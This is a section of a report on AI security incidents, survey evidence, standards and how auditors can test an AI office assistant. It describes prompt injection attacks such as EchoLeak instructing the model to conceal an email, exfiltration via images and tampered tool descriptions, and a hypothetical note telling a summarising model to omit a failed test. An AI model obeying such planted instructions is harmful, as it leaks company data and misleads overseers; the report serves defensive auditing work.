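
### Which incidents become public

These cases can't establish how common each kind of failure is. A case becomes public only if someone discovers it and then discloses it. Meta's exposure became public because a journalist saw internal documents. Binance could hardly have hidden the loss of $6.3 billion, but a company that loses a few contracts may never notice, or may decide not to disclose it. Moore's canaries revealed breaches at three hosting providers, none of which had known about them.

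Some kinds of attack are also easier to discover than others. When an intruder uses a stolen token, the logs may show a login from an unfamiliar address, which helped Cloudflare reconstruct the theft. A prompt injection may leave only permitted file accesses in the log. EchoLeak's instruction not to mention the email would have made that attack even harder to notice. The known cases therefore probably understate the share of attacks that manipulate a model.

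Publicity, by contrast, can make AI attacks look more common than they are in practice when a list of incidents includes demonstrations by security companies. These companies look for new kinds of attack on famous products and have good reason to publish what they find. EchoLeak and Lilli both became known this way, and CodeWall's account of Lilli ends with an invitation to potential customers.

Incident databases don't remove these biases. The editors of the AI Incident Database count Lilli as an incident, not just a vulnerability, because CodeWall reported getting into the live system. This rule is reasonable, but it puts a researcher's test in the same category as the Drift thefts. The OECD's AI incident monitor collects cases from news reports, so it misses anything journalists don't cover.

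First reports can also understate the damage. When Google published its advisory on Drift on 26 August 2025, Salesloft had indicated that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. Two days later, Google reported that the intruder had also read email from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

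## Surveys and company disclosures

Surveys can reach companies whose incidents never became public, because people will often tell a researcher in confidence what they wouldn't tell a journalist, but the researcher usually has to take their word for it. Telemetry, the records that software automatically makes of what people do, doesn't rely on their accounts but covers only activity the software can observe. Anyone can read what companies disclose in annual reports and policies, but the companies decide what to include.

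### What breached organisations report

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The researchers conducted 3,558 interviews, about six per organisation, according to *Policy without control* (2026), ComplexDiscovery's analysis of the report's findings and method. The table compares the results with those of the 2025 edition.

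| Finding | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with a breach of an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Share of those that lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Organisations without a finished AI policy | 63% | 68% |
| Organisations with an incident involving unapproved AI tools | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of a breach involving unapproved AI tools | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
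| Average cost of any breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |

The policy figure combines organisations that had no AI policy (35% in 2026, down from 41% the year before) with those still writing one (33%, up from 22%). The share with a finished policy therefore also fell. Ponemon draws a new sample each year, so the change doesn't show that any particular organisation made progress or fell behind.

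An organisation may have a policy without enforcing it. Only 38% of the organisations had a strict approval process for new AI systems, and 25% tested their AI by attacking it. Attack testing was the only one of six comparable measures that had become more common since 2025.

Unapproved tools, often called shadow AI, are AI services that staff use without the organisation's permission. Organisations can report only the incidents they detect, so better detection could explain part of the rise from 20% to 43%. However, the share of organisations that regularly check for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29% over the same period. The tools may not be the reason these breaches cost more, since large organisations may have both more unapproved tools and more expensive breaches.

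IBM (2026) reports that the most common causes of AI breaches were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). This supports SRLabs' view that attackers usually get in through ordinary weaknesses, although an organisation is also more likely to notice a stolen credential than a prompt injection.

Attacks on the model itself were among the most expensive. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average cost at $5.89 million for prompt injection and $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. These averages come from few cases. About 126 of the 602 organisations had an AI breach, and at most 27% of those, or about 34, can have reported prompt injection. One or two very large losses could change the average considerably. The researchers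 also extrapolated the costs instead of taking them from financial records.

Cost figures are also easy to misquote. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives $6 million as the average cost of a data breach, but that is IBM's figure for breaches in which the attackers used AI. This category is separate from attacks on an organisation's own AI. For example, a criminal who uses AI to imitate a manager's voice may never interact with the company's AI assistant.

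### The missing comparison

Access controls may well prevent AI breaches, but the 92% figure is little evidence of that unless we also know how many organisations without a breach lacked the controls.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms suffer a breach, and 92 of those 100 lacked control X. The table shows what this would mean if different shares of the other 900 firms also lacked X.

| Unbreached firms that lacked X | Breach rate without X | Breach rate with X |
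|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92 of 542 (17%) | 8 of 458 (2%) |
| 92% | 92 of 920 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| 99% | 92 of 983 (9%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

The statement "92% of breached firms lacked X" is true in all three cases. In the first, firms without X are about ten times as likely to suffer a breach as firms with it. In the second, X makes no difference. In the third, firms with X are breached much more often, perhaps because only the most frequently attacked firms install it.

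IBM's figures allow a partial check. Only 40% of the 602 organisations used access controls on their AI models and data, so about 361 did not. Of the 126 organisations that had an AI breach, about 116 (92%) lacked these controls, compared with about 245 (51%) of the other 476. On these numbers, 32% of organisations without access controls had an AI breach, compared with 4% of those with them. This comparison is much better evidence for access controls than the 92% figure alone.

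The calculation is still not conclusive. It assumes that the 92% and the 40% refer to the same controls, but people whose AI system has just been breached may decide in hindsight that their controls weren't "proper", while people at other organisations have had no reason to doubt theirs. That would exaggerate the difference. On the other hand, an organisation that hardly uses AI has little need for AI access controls and little for an attacker to break into, which would make the controls look less useful than they are. Every organisation in the study had also suffered a breach of some kind, so the comparison doesn't cover organisations that avoided breaches altogether.

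According to ComplexDiscovery, the researchers also acknowledge that they did not choose the organisations at random or test whether those that declined to take part were different. They believe the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. The 68% of these 602 organisations without a finished policy therefore can't be read as an estimate for companies in general.

IBM also sells products that the findings favour. It says that extensive use of AI and automation in security work saves an average of $1.93 million per breach. But organisations that buy such tools may also have better staff and procedures, and the study did not adjust for this. Nothing suggests that IBM invented the figure, but a sponsor with no security products to sell might have been more cautious about calling it a saving.

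### A random sample of businesses

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the UK's technology and interior ministries (DSIT and the Home Office), covers a random sample of businesses, whether or not anyone has attacked them. The polling company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and weighted the answers to represent UK businesses by size, sector and region.

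About 21% of businesses, and 45% of those with at least 250 employees, had adopted some AI tools. Ipsos asked the 31% of businesses that were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it whether they had AI security practices. Of these, 24% had such practices, 38% planned to introduce them within a year and 31% had no plans to.

The 24% figure includes businesses that were only thinking about AI and had little to protect yet. Even if every business with security practices had already adopted AI, they would make up only about 35% of adopters (24% of 31%, divided by 21%). So most UK businesses with AI tools had no specific security practices for them, as far as the respondents knew.

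Respondents often didn't know the answers. Ipsos asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security, yet 22% of businesses could not say whether they had insurance against cyber attacks. In businesses with fewer than ten employees, only 3% of respondents worked in IT, and many were owners or chief executives. Such a respondent may sincerely report that AI is "not relevant" to the business, as 45% did, while an employee uses a chatbot to write to customers.

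The survey also reports much lower costs than IBM's average of almost $5 million. Among businesses that reported a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and 95% put the cost at £4,000 or less. These results don't conflict. The UK survey counts attempted attacks, mostly fraudulent emails, and most UK businesses are very small. IBM's study covers breaches that exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records, and a few large losses raise an average much more than a median. A small firm that used IBM's average to set its security budget would greatly overestimate its likely loss.

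The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) found the UK statistics clear and impartial, but said that DSIT should state margins of error more plainly. IBM's study can't have meaningful margins of error, because its sample isn't random.

The survey also found that only 15% of businesses reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% looked further along the supply chain. Even among large businesses, the shares were only 48% and 24%. Few businesses would therefore have discovered that their AI provider, like Novita and Atlas Cloud, was forwarding prompts to another company.

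Some survey questions are hard for even well-informed respondents to answer. In a survey that the security company Thales commissioned from 451 Research, 34% of organisations said they knew where all their data was, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the other 66% may know where nearly all of it is. Some of the 34% are probably wrong, because an organisation can have copies of its data that it doesn't know about. An auditor who gets a confident "yes" to this question should ask to see the organisation's list of where its data is stored.

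### What employees put into AI tools

Telemetry is useful because employees may not remember, or may not want to admit, what they typed into a chatbot. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* uses records from the company's monitoring software at 222 clients with hundreds of thousands of employees. In 2025, 39.7% of these employees' interactions with AI tools involved typing or pasting sensitive data. Cyberhaven calculates that the average employee entered sensitive data about once every three days.

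Cyberhaven's figure counts data that each client's own rules marked as sensitive and leaves out clients that marked everything as sensitive, so two companies whose staff behave identically could get very different results. Entering sensitive data also doesn't necessarily leak it. If a purchasing clerk pastes a supplier's contract into an assistant the company bought for this purpose, the software may record a sensitive interaction even though the clerk followed the rules.

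The type of account matters more, because the employer's contract and retention settings don't apply to personal accounts. Cyberhaven found that 32.3% of ChatGPT use and 58.2% of Claude use at these companies went through personal accounts. Multiplying these shares by 39.7% would not reliably estimate how much sensitive data went into personal accounts, because employees may be more careful with one kind of account than the other.

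A later update from Cyberhaven reports that movements of data into and out of online AI applications rose from 21.2 million in June 2025 to 38.1 million in June 2026. The share of employees using these applications reached 37.7%, after staying near 35% for the first five months of 2026. This suggests that existing users were moving more data, although the total would also rise if Cyberhaven gained clients. The total also includes downloads, so the 80% increase doesn't measure how much more data employees put into AI tools.

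Averages also hide large differences between employees. Akamai (2026), another security company, reports that nearly half of AI use at companies bypasses corporate security. It adds that a fairly small group of heavy users accounts for much of the activity and is more likely to upload files and enter sensitive data. An auditor with limited time could learn more from the logs of the 20 heaviest users than from a random sample of staff.

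Surveys can cover AI use that monitoring software misses, such as on a private phone. The National Cybersecurity Alliance and the company CybSafe polled 6,500 people in seven countries, and 43% said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, according to ASIS International. Cyberhaven's similar figure of 39.7% is a share of interactions rather than people, so the poll does not confirm it. If every employee used AI ten times a day and entered sensitive data once a year, the poll's figure could reach 100% while Cyberhaven's stayed close to zero.

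Cyberhaven sells software to control these flows of data, and its commercial interest is clearest in its risk ratings. Its own AI agent rated 82% of the 100 most-used AI applications as "medium", "high" or "critical" risk. Without the "medium" group, the share falls to 60%. The counts of data movements are more reliable than the ratings because they involve less judgement. But they come only from companies that chose to buy monitoring software, which may have been unusually worried about leaks or unusually strict about preventing them.

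### What the largest companies disclose

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined what large companies say publicly about the risks of AI. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They searched the companies' websites, collected an annual report from every company and used AI agents to look for anything they had missed. They also emailed the companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied. In total, they collected 539 documents.

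Software then searched the documents for 165 terms connected with AI and its risks, and a language model compared each matching passage with a list of 24 risks. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. A general remark about privacy didn't count unless the company linked it to AI. A human reviewer checked every company's final classification on every risk.

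| | 100 largest companies | Estimate for the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged no AI risk | 32% | 62% |
| Acknowledged loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Acknowledged security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 15% | 2.4% |
| Acknowledged the use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |

Companies were more than twice as likely to mention attackers who use AI as to mention weaknesses in AI systems. Even in industries that experts had rated extremely vulnerable to such weaknesses, only 26% of the largest companies mentioned them.

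The 2.4% estimate is imprecise because it includes only one company from the random sample. Each company in the sample represents nine, so that company was counted nine times and added to 15 of the largest companies. A second company from the sample would have raised the estimate to 3.3%. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.5% to 6.4%. The privacy estimate is more reliable because it includes ten companies from the sample.

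Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement also takes judgement. When human coders read the same passages, their agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any risk ranged from 0.43 to 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model agreed with the humans somewhat better than they agreed with each other. Small differences between risks therefore mean little, but this level of disagreement is unlikely to explain why a third of the largest companies appeared to mention no risks.

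The study left out documents about individual models, which is where AI developers usually publish their prompt injection results, so a developer that discusses such attacks only there would count as not having mentioned them. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they were not publicly listed when the researchers drew the sample. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, and some of the companies studied also fund the research group. The researchers say these funders did not influence the results.

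A company may have good AI security controls without disclosing them, or may mention the risk without having done anything about it. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure to reduce AI risks, while only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging a risk. Companies rarely connected a measure to a particular risk. An auditor who reads in an annual report that a company has "human oversight" of its AI still has to find out who oversees it and whether they would see an email from the office assistant before it was sent.

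## Standards, certificates and third-party audits

An auditor needs criteria to judge a company's "human oversight." Laws, standards and lists of controls supply them, and several that deal with AI security appeared or changed in 2026. Some concern how a company manages its AI, and others concern how the system behaves. It is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

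Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets the Act's security requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Hijacking an assistant with an email is one such attempt. Providers also need measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

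The article sets no threshold that a system must meet. A provider has to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how often attacks succeed. Someone has to decide what success rate is acceptable for each system, since 2% might be tolerable in one and unacceptable in another. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, compares the article's wording with machine learning research and also identifies shortcomings.

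Most office assistants will fall outside Article 15. The high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III include recruitment, credit checks, insurance pricing and education, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A recruiter's CV-screening system, which hidden text in a CV could fool, would therefore count as high-risk, but an assistant that answers suppliers' emails probably wouldn't.

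The requirements don't apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Legal 500 points out that these dates won't move if the supporting standards are late. A system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

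Those supporting standards will largely determine what an auditor checks. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). The draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, was open for public comment until 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body DIN (2026). Its abstract repeats Article 15's list of attacks almost word for word. According to the abstract, the standard will also provide objective criteria, which the article lacks.

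The 2026 regulation adds another route. A high-risk system automatically counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it comes under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets certain conditions in that act. An auditor who receives a declaration of compliance should therefore ask which route the provider took and whether anyone tested the attacks specific to AI. Often nobody outside the company will have tested them, because biometric systems are the only Annex III systems on the regulation's list of those for which outside assessors can be designated. Providers of other Annex III systems assess themselves.

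### Drafts from NIST and a new ISO standard

NIST has two relevant projects, and neither is finished. NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025, and its *Cyber AI Profile* page still lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". According to *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026), the profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI and consists of recommended considerations instead of requirements. An auditor can therefore use it to plan questions, but not to pass or fail a company.

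The other project may be more useful to auditors because it adapts SP 800-53, NIST's existing catalogue of security controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned versions for AI assistants, single agents, groups of agents, predictive AI and AI developers. So far NIST has published a concept paper and one annotated outline, which covers only predictive AI, such as a loan classifier. NIST added "Super Intelligence" to the project's name in October 2026 to comply with an executive order, but did not change the project's earlier documents.

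ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, is a security companion to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. ISO (2026) describes ISO/IEC 27090 as guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating threats specific to AI systems throughout their life cycle. The guidance can help an auditor decide what to look for, but a supplier who claims to be "certified to 27090" should have to explain what the certifier counted as a failure.

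### Controls that an auditor can check

OWASP, a community that writes open guidance on software security, publishes a more technical list, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. The current version, 1.0, has 12 chapters containing 191 requirements, each intended to be testable. Level 1 requirements apply to every AI system, Level 2 to systems that face customers or process personal data, and Level 3 to systems such as critical infrastructure. An AI office assistant with access to personnel files needs at least Level 2. OWASP leaves governance to other standards, including ISO/IEC 42001.

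The requirements for agents resemble a list of the failures in recent incidents. *OWASP AISVS 1.0* (Beard) includes human approval for high-impact actions, checks on which tools an agent may use, a way to stop the agent, and screening of tool results for indirect prompt injection. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a separate Agent Control Standard and a new edition of its list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models.

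A company may meet a testable requirement and still be poorly protected. One AISVS requirement is that an agent's identity credentials "rotate on a defined schedule", meaning that the company regularly replaces them. Replacing them once a year would satisfy that wording, but the thief who used Drift's tokens needed less than two weeks. An auditor can also easily verify that a company has a filter to screen tool results, but adaptive attackers got past most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested.

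The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix comes with instructions for auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), published in June, are for audits of companies that build applications on top of models. Under the control on input validation, the auditor has six things to check:

- whether the company has documented processes for detecting hostile inputs;
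- whether its technical filters address threats specific to AI and receive regular updates;
- whether it holds periodic red-team exercises;
- whether the reports from those exercises lead to improvements;
- whether it monitors how well the filters work;
- whether it reviews the filters as threats change.

An auditor could complete nearly all of this by reading documents. Checking the filters against threats might mean attacking them or only reading the supplier's description, and competent auditors could reasonably choose differently. The control doesn't set a limit on how many attacks may succeed, but it does lead the auditor to the red-team reports, which should record how many did.

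The table compares the criteria as they stood in late 2026.

| Criteria | Status | On manipulation | On data exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Law, but not yet applicable | Resistance to outsiders altering the system, including by poisoning | Measures against "confidentiality attacks" |
| NIST profile and overlays | Drafts | Recommendations on securing AI components | Overlays to protect training data, weights and settings |
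| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published, with certification | Policy, roles and monitoring | Oversight of suppliers |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published as guidance | Threats specific to AI and responses to them | Included among those threats where they affect confidentiality |
| AISVS | Version 1.0 | Input checks, limits on agents, resistance to attack | Access control, memory, embeddings and logs |
| AI Controls Matrix | Version 1.1, with auditing guidelines | Input and output checks, red-team reports | Leaks through answers, storage of passwords and tokens |

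AISVS and the AI Controls Matrix are the most practical starting points for the purchasing company because an auditor can apply them to an office assistant now. The company can also write specific requirements into its contract, which the supplier must then meet regardless of what the law requires of high-risk systems.

### The 136 concerns

Vague criteria can cause security problems. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reviews three older frameworks line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each framework separately, looking for recommendations that could weaken security if a company followed them as written. They discarded concerns they couldn't agree on, and four industry experts checked the rest. The final list contained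 136 concerns.

Many of the concerns were about missing or unclear instructions. In ALTAI, processes described in too little detail to follow safely accounted for about a third of the total risk score. The researchers calculated that NIST's framework left 69% of the risks they identified unaddressed, and that the ICO toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved.

Those percentages describe the researchers' own list of concerns, and the researchers also estimated the likelihood and severity of each concern themselves. The figures don't mean that 69% of attacks would succeed against a company that followed NIST's framework, and the study didn't compare companies that used the frameworks with companies that didn't. The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but this doesn't show that those concerns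 would lead to actual harm.

The study also acknowledges that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were meant for other purposes, protecting people's rights and promoting trustworthy AI. It criticises the use of such documents as security manuals. This narrower criticism is convincing, and it gives auditors a practical test that also works for newer criteria. If two auditors could read the same sentence and reach opposite verdicts, they need to agree on a more exact version before starting work.

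### What a certificate attests

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 may attest that somebody is responsible for the office assistant, that the company reviews its suppliers, and that staff record incidents. Beard argues that governance documents alone don't prove that AI controls work. Beard's employer, LRQA, sells security testing and so benefits from this argument, but the EchoLeak attack on Copilot supports it. EchoLeak got past three safeguards, and an auditor who checked only whether they existed would have found all three in place.

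Certificates can also be based on other certificates. For the control on independent assessments, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors obtain existing reports, such as a SOC 2 report on a service provider's controls or a certificate under ISO 27001, the general standard for managing information security. Auditors must check whether those reports covered risks specific to AI. Otherwise, they may draw conclusions about an AI assistant from an examination that covered only a document-storage service.

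Leading AI developers usually disclose ISO and SOC 2 certifications on their websites and commission outside tests of particular model abilities, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking the developers' company-wide governance.

Auditing a company's processes can still prevent break-ins that begin with ordinary weaknesses. If a certifier had asked Drift's customers to list every outside service with access to customer records, and the restrictions on each token, they might have added the missing limits on which IP addresses could use the tokens.

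A certificate's scope statement names the services and locations covered. It may not include the supplier's AI assistant if the supplier added the assistant after the audit or runs it through another company. The audit report is more useful to a buyer than the scope statement because it may list exceptions that don't appear on the certificate.

### Four levels of assurance

In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much the auditors verify for themselves.

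At AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor would verify the company's claims continuously and could rule out significant deception.

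An AAL-1 audit can reach an accurate conclusion if the company is honest, but a false one if the company hides its worst test results. Readers who know the audit's level know to allow for this, but the label "independently audited" alone doesn't alert them to the risk.

The proposal also extends audits to the whole organisation, including AI that the company uses only internally. Even a thorough audit of Meta's public products could have missed the in-house agent behind its forum incident. An audit of a company's office assistant should therefore also cover the experimental versions its own engineers use, which may have wider permissions and fewer filters.

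Audits at higher levels cost more, and Brundage and colleagues warn that checking could become box-ticking if the standards are poor. Their many co-authors include people from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models for AI developers, and from the testing company UL Solutions. These organisations could gain work if the proposal succeeds. Even so, stating how much an auditor verified would cost almost nothing and would benefit smaller audits too.

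### What deeper access adds

Black-box access, where the auditor can only query the system, limits an audit more for some claims than for others. The table shows this for several claims a supplier might make about an office assistant.

| Claim | What queries can establish | What deeper access adds |
|---|---|---|
| It resists hostile emails | How often the auditor's own attacks succeed | Whether the supplier trained on the same attacks, and what earlier tests found |
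| The provider deletes prompts after 30 days | Very little, unless a canary turns up later | Storage settings, deletion records and interviews with engineers |
| Employees see only files they may open | Whether the assistant refused the requests tried | The full list of permissions, including the service account's |
| The model has no backdoor | Nothing, if someone hid it well | Who controlled the training, though still no proof |

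Brundage and colleagues complain that most outside assessments of AI developers use public information and products. Such information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Suppose a developer reports that 0.2% of attacks succeeded. An auditor with access to the test logs may discover that the developer tested five versions of the system prompt and reported only the best result, which an auditor could not learn by querying the finished product.

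Outside tests, though, don't depend on the company's honesty, and other people can repeat them. Moore's canaries exposed breaches at three hosting providers that hadn't noticed them. An auditor who interviewed those providers' engineers and read their incident records would have concluded that nothing was wrong, even if everyone had told the truth. A good audit therefore uses the company's records to decide what to test, then checks the records against the results.

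### The auditor as another store of secrets

An auditor with deep access to the office assistant may collect its system prompt, its permissions, samples of its logs and a list of successful attacks. Anyone who broke into the auditor's computers would get the company's data and instructions for stealing more of it. An audit firm with ten such clients would be a more attractive target than any one of them. Gomez and colleagues describe this as a basic trade-off, because technical information improves the conclusions but also increases the security risk.

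Several safeguards can reduce the risk that an audit itself exposes sensitive material. Tiered access gives each auditor only the kind of information that the task requires. In a clean room, auditors examine the material in a controlled environment and can't take copies out. Limits on the time and rate of access reduce how much an intruder could copy with a stolen login. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

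Another suggestion is to use AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. This keeps the documents inside the company, but the auditor then relies on a model that reads text written by the people under audit. A sentence in an engineer's notes could instruct the model to leave out a failed test. The model needs the same protection against indirect prompt injection as any other AI system, and the auditor should compare some of the summaries with the originals.

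A company can avoid sharing much of this by using internal auditors. They normally report to the board, so that the managers they examine don't control them, but they still work for the company. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists and decides how much each one may see. The weakness for outsiders who rely on the result is that a company employee controls what the specialists see.

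Deciding what the auditor should keep is also difficult. Deleting everything at the end protects the client, but nobody can then check how the auditor reached the conclusion. One solution is for the client to store the evidence, sealed so that neither side can alter it unnoticed, while the auditor keeps only what is needed to verify it later.

### Who controls what the public learns

According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers usually give outside evaluators access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what gets published.

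A supplier that chooses which test results to publish can mislead customers even if every published result is accurate. Suppose an AI assistant is insecure enough to fail half of all security tests. If the supplier commissions three independent tests, the assistant has a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, chance of passing at least one. The supplier can publish the pass and keep the failures private. A customer who sees one favourable report can't tell whether it was the only test or the best of three.

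Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, since disclosing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers and test logs may contain customers' data. Brundage and colleagues accept shortened or redacted public reports if the company's board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full version. They would also let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

It can be hard to tell whether a company that requests changes to a report is correcting errors or pressuring the auditor. McKinsey's staff reportedly changed CodeWall's account of the Lilli flaw, and readers of the final version cannot tell whether the changes removed mistakes or uncomfortable facts. An auditor can reduce this doubt by agreeing with the company in advance that the report will list what the company refused to show and which passages it asked to remove.

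Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit work and the industry. These measures don't remove the main conflict of interest, which is that the audited company usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for research into other ways to pay auditors, but a fund or regulator that paid them would need its own rules for choosing them.

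Regulators can get access without the company's consent. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the EU's AI Office can order a company to provide access to its AI systems and explain them. It can also inspect the company's premises and appoint independent auditors. A company that supplies misleading information risks a fine. These powers cover AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. They don't cover a customer that only uses such a system, and many assistants combine parts from several companies. The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations, but it has to respect confidentiality, so the auditors' evidence may stay private.

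### When findings expire

Certification and annual audits happen on a fixed schedule, but AI systems change whenever a supplier updates them. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that leading developers release a major model about every 110 days. At that rate, an audited model could have three successors before the next annual audit.

Gomez and colleagues expect audit findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because both models and attacks change. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who has authority to stop a release last longest. An audit of the office assistant might therefore need new attack tests after every model update, but could rely on last year's review of who approves new tools if the procedure hasn't changed.

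Brundage and colleagues want each finding to expire automatically when the conditions behind it no longer hold. They propose periodic in-depth reviews, extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of the parts that change fastest. The Cloud Security Alliance requires part of this, with independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes.

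It is hard to decide which changes count as significant. If any edit to the system prompt cancels a finding, audits will expire too soon to be useful to customers. But a supplier could give the assistant access to the payroll system and keep its favourable report if only a new model counts. An auditor can partly avoid these problems by stating the conditions under which each finding holds. For example, the finding that employees can't reach payroll data could lapse when someone connects a new data source or changes the service account, but stay valid when the supplier rewrites the assistant's greeting.

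## How an audit should test resistance to manipulation

Before anyone attacks the office assistant, the auditor and the company have to agree on what would count as a failure. Allahbakhsh and colleagues put this at the start of their test procedure, because testers otherwise can't tell a security failure from an ordinary mistake. The purchasing company could set three rules:

- the assistant must not send the contents of company files outside the firm unless an employee has approved the message;
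- it must not leave a message out of a summary because an outsider's email told it to;
- it must not save a note that changes how it handles later requests unless the employee asked for one.

A published list of attackers' goals can help the company think of harms it has missed. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 goals and 40 techniques for reaching them. The report compares its framework with several others and gives only its own full marks, but a long list is useful for this purpose even if that comparison is biased.

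SRLabs tests an AI product's configuration and permissions first, then the software around the model, and the model last. The early checks are quick, but measuring how often attacks on the model succeed takes hundreds of attempts. Testers who follow this order may run out of time before they reach the model and miss an attack like EchoLeak, so the audit contract should reserve time for the model tests.

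### Inputs, actions and ways out

The auditor begins with three lists. Companies rarely have complete ones, so each needs a check against the running system.

| What to list | Entries for the office assistant | How to find missing entries |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Emails, attachments, calendar invitations, contracts that suppliers drafted, web pages, tool results, tool descriptions, saved notes | Put a harmless unique word in each possible source and see whether it appears in the context |
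| Actions | Searching mail and files, sending mail, opening web pages, saving notes | Compare the documentation with the tools that the application actually offers the model |
| Routes out | Emails, web requests, images and links in answers, files shared with outsiders, internal services that can reach the internet | Record the network traffic of the assistant and the employee's computer during ordinary tasks |

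Tool descriptions, the short texts that explain to the model what each tool does, are easy to forget, and an outside supplier may write them. SRLabs compares each description with what the tool does, because a tampered tool can return correct results while copying files elsewhere.

Some routes out are indirect. SRLabs warns that an agent without internet access may still be able to reach an internal store of software packages that does have access. EchoLeak used an approved Teams service in much the same way. The auditor should therefore find out what each internal service available to the assistant can itself contact.

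Eight sources of text and five routes out make 40 combinations, too many to test equally well. The testers can start with sources that any stranger can write to and routes that need no approval. For this assistant, that means an email from an unknown sender and an image in the answer.

### Permissions and approval steps

In an illustrative example from SRLabs, a helpdesk assistant has six permissions but needs only two: reading the user's own request and searching public help articles. It can also read everyone else's requests, read the internal wiki, manage user accounts, and use a login token that works outside the application. An attacker who fools the assistant can use all six.

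The purchasing assistant needs to read one employee's mail, search contracts and reply to suppliers. The auditor should try every other action with the assistant's own credentials, since the settings page may be wrong or out of date. The auditor should also try the access token from an unfamiliar computer. If it works there, a thief could use it as the intruder used Drift's tokens. The auditor should report any unnecessary permission, even if no attack has yet exploited it.

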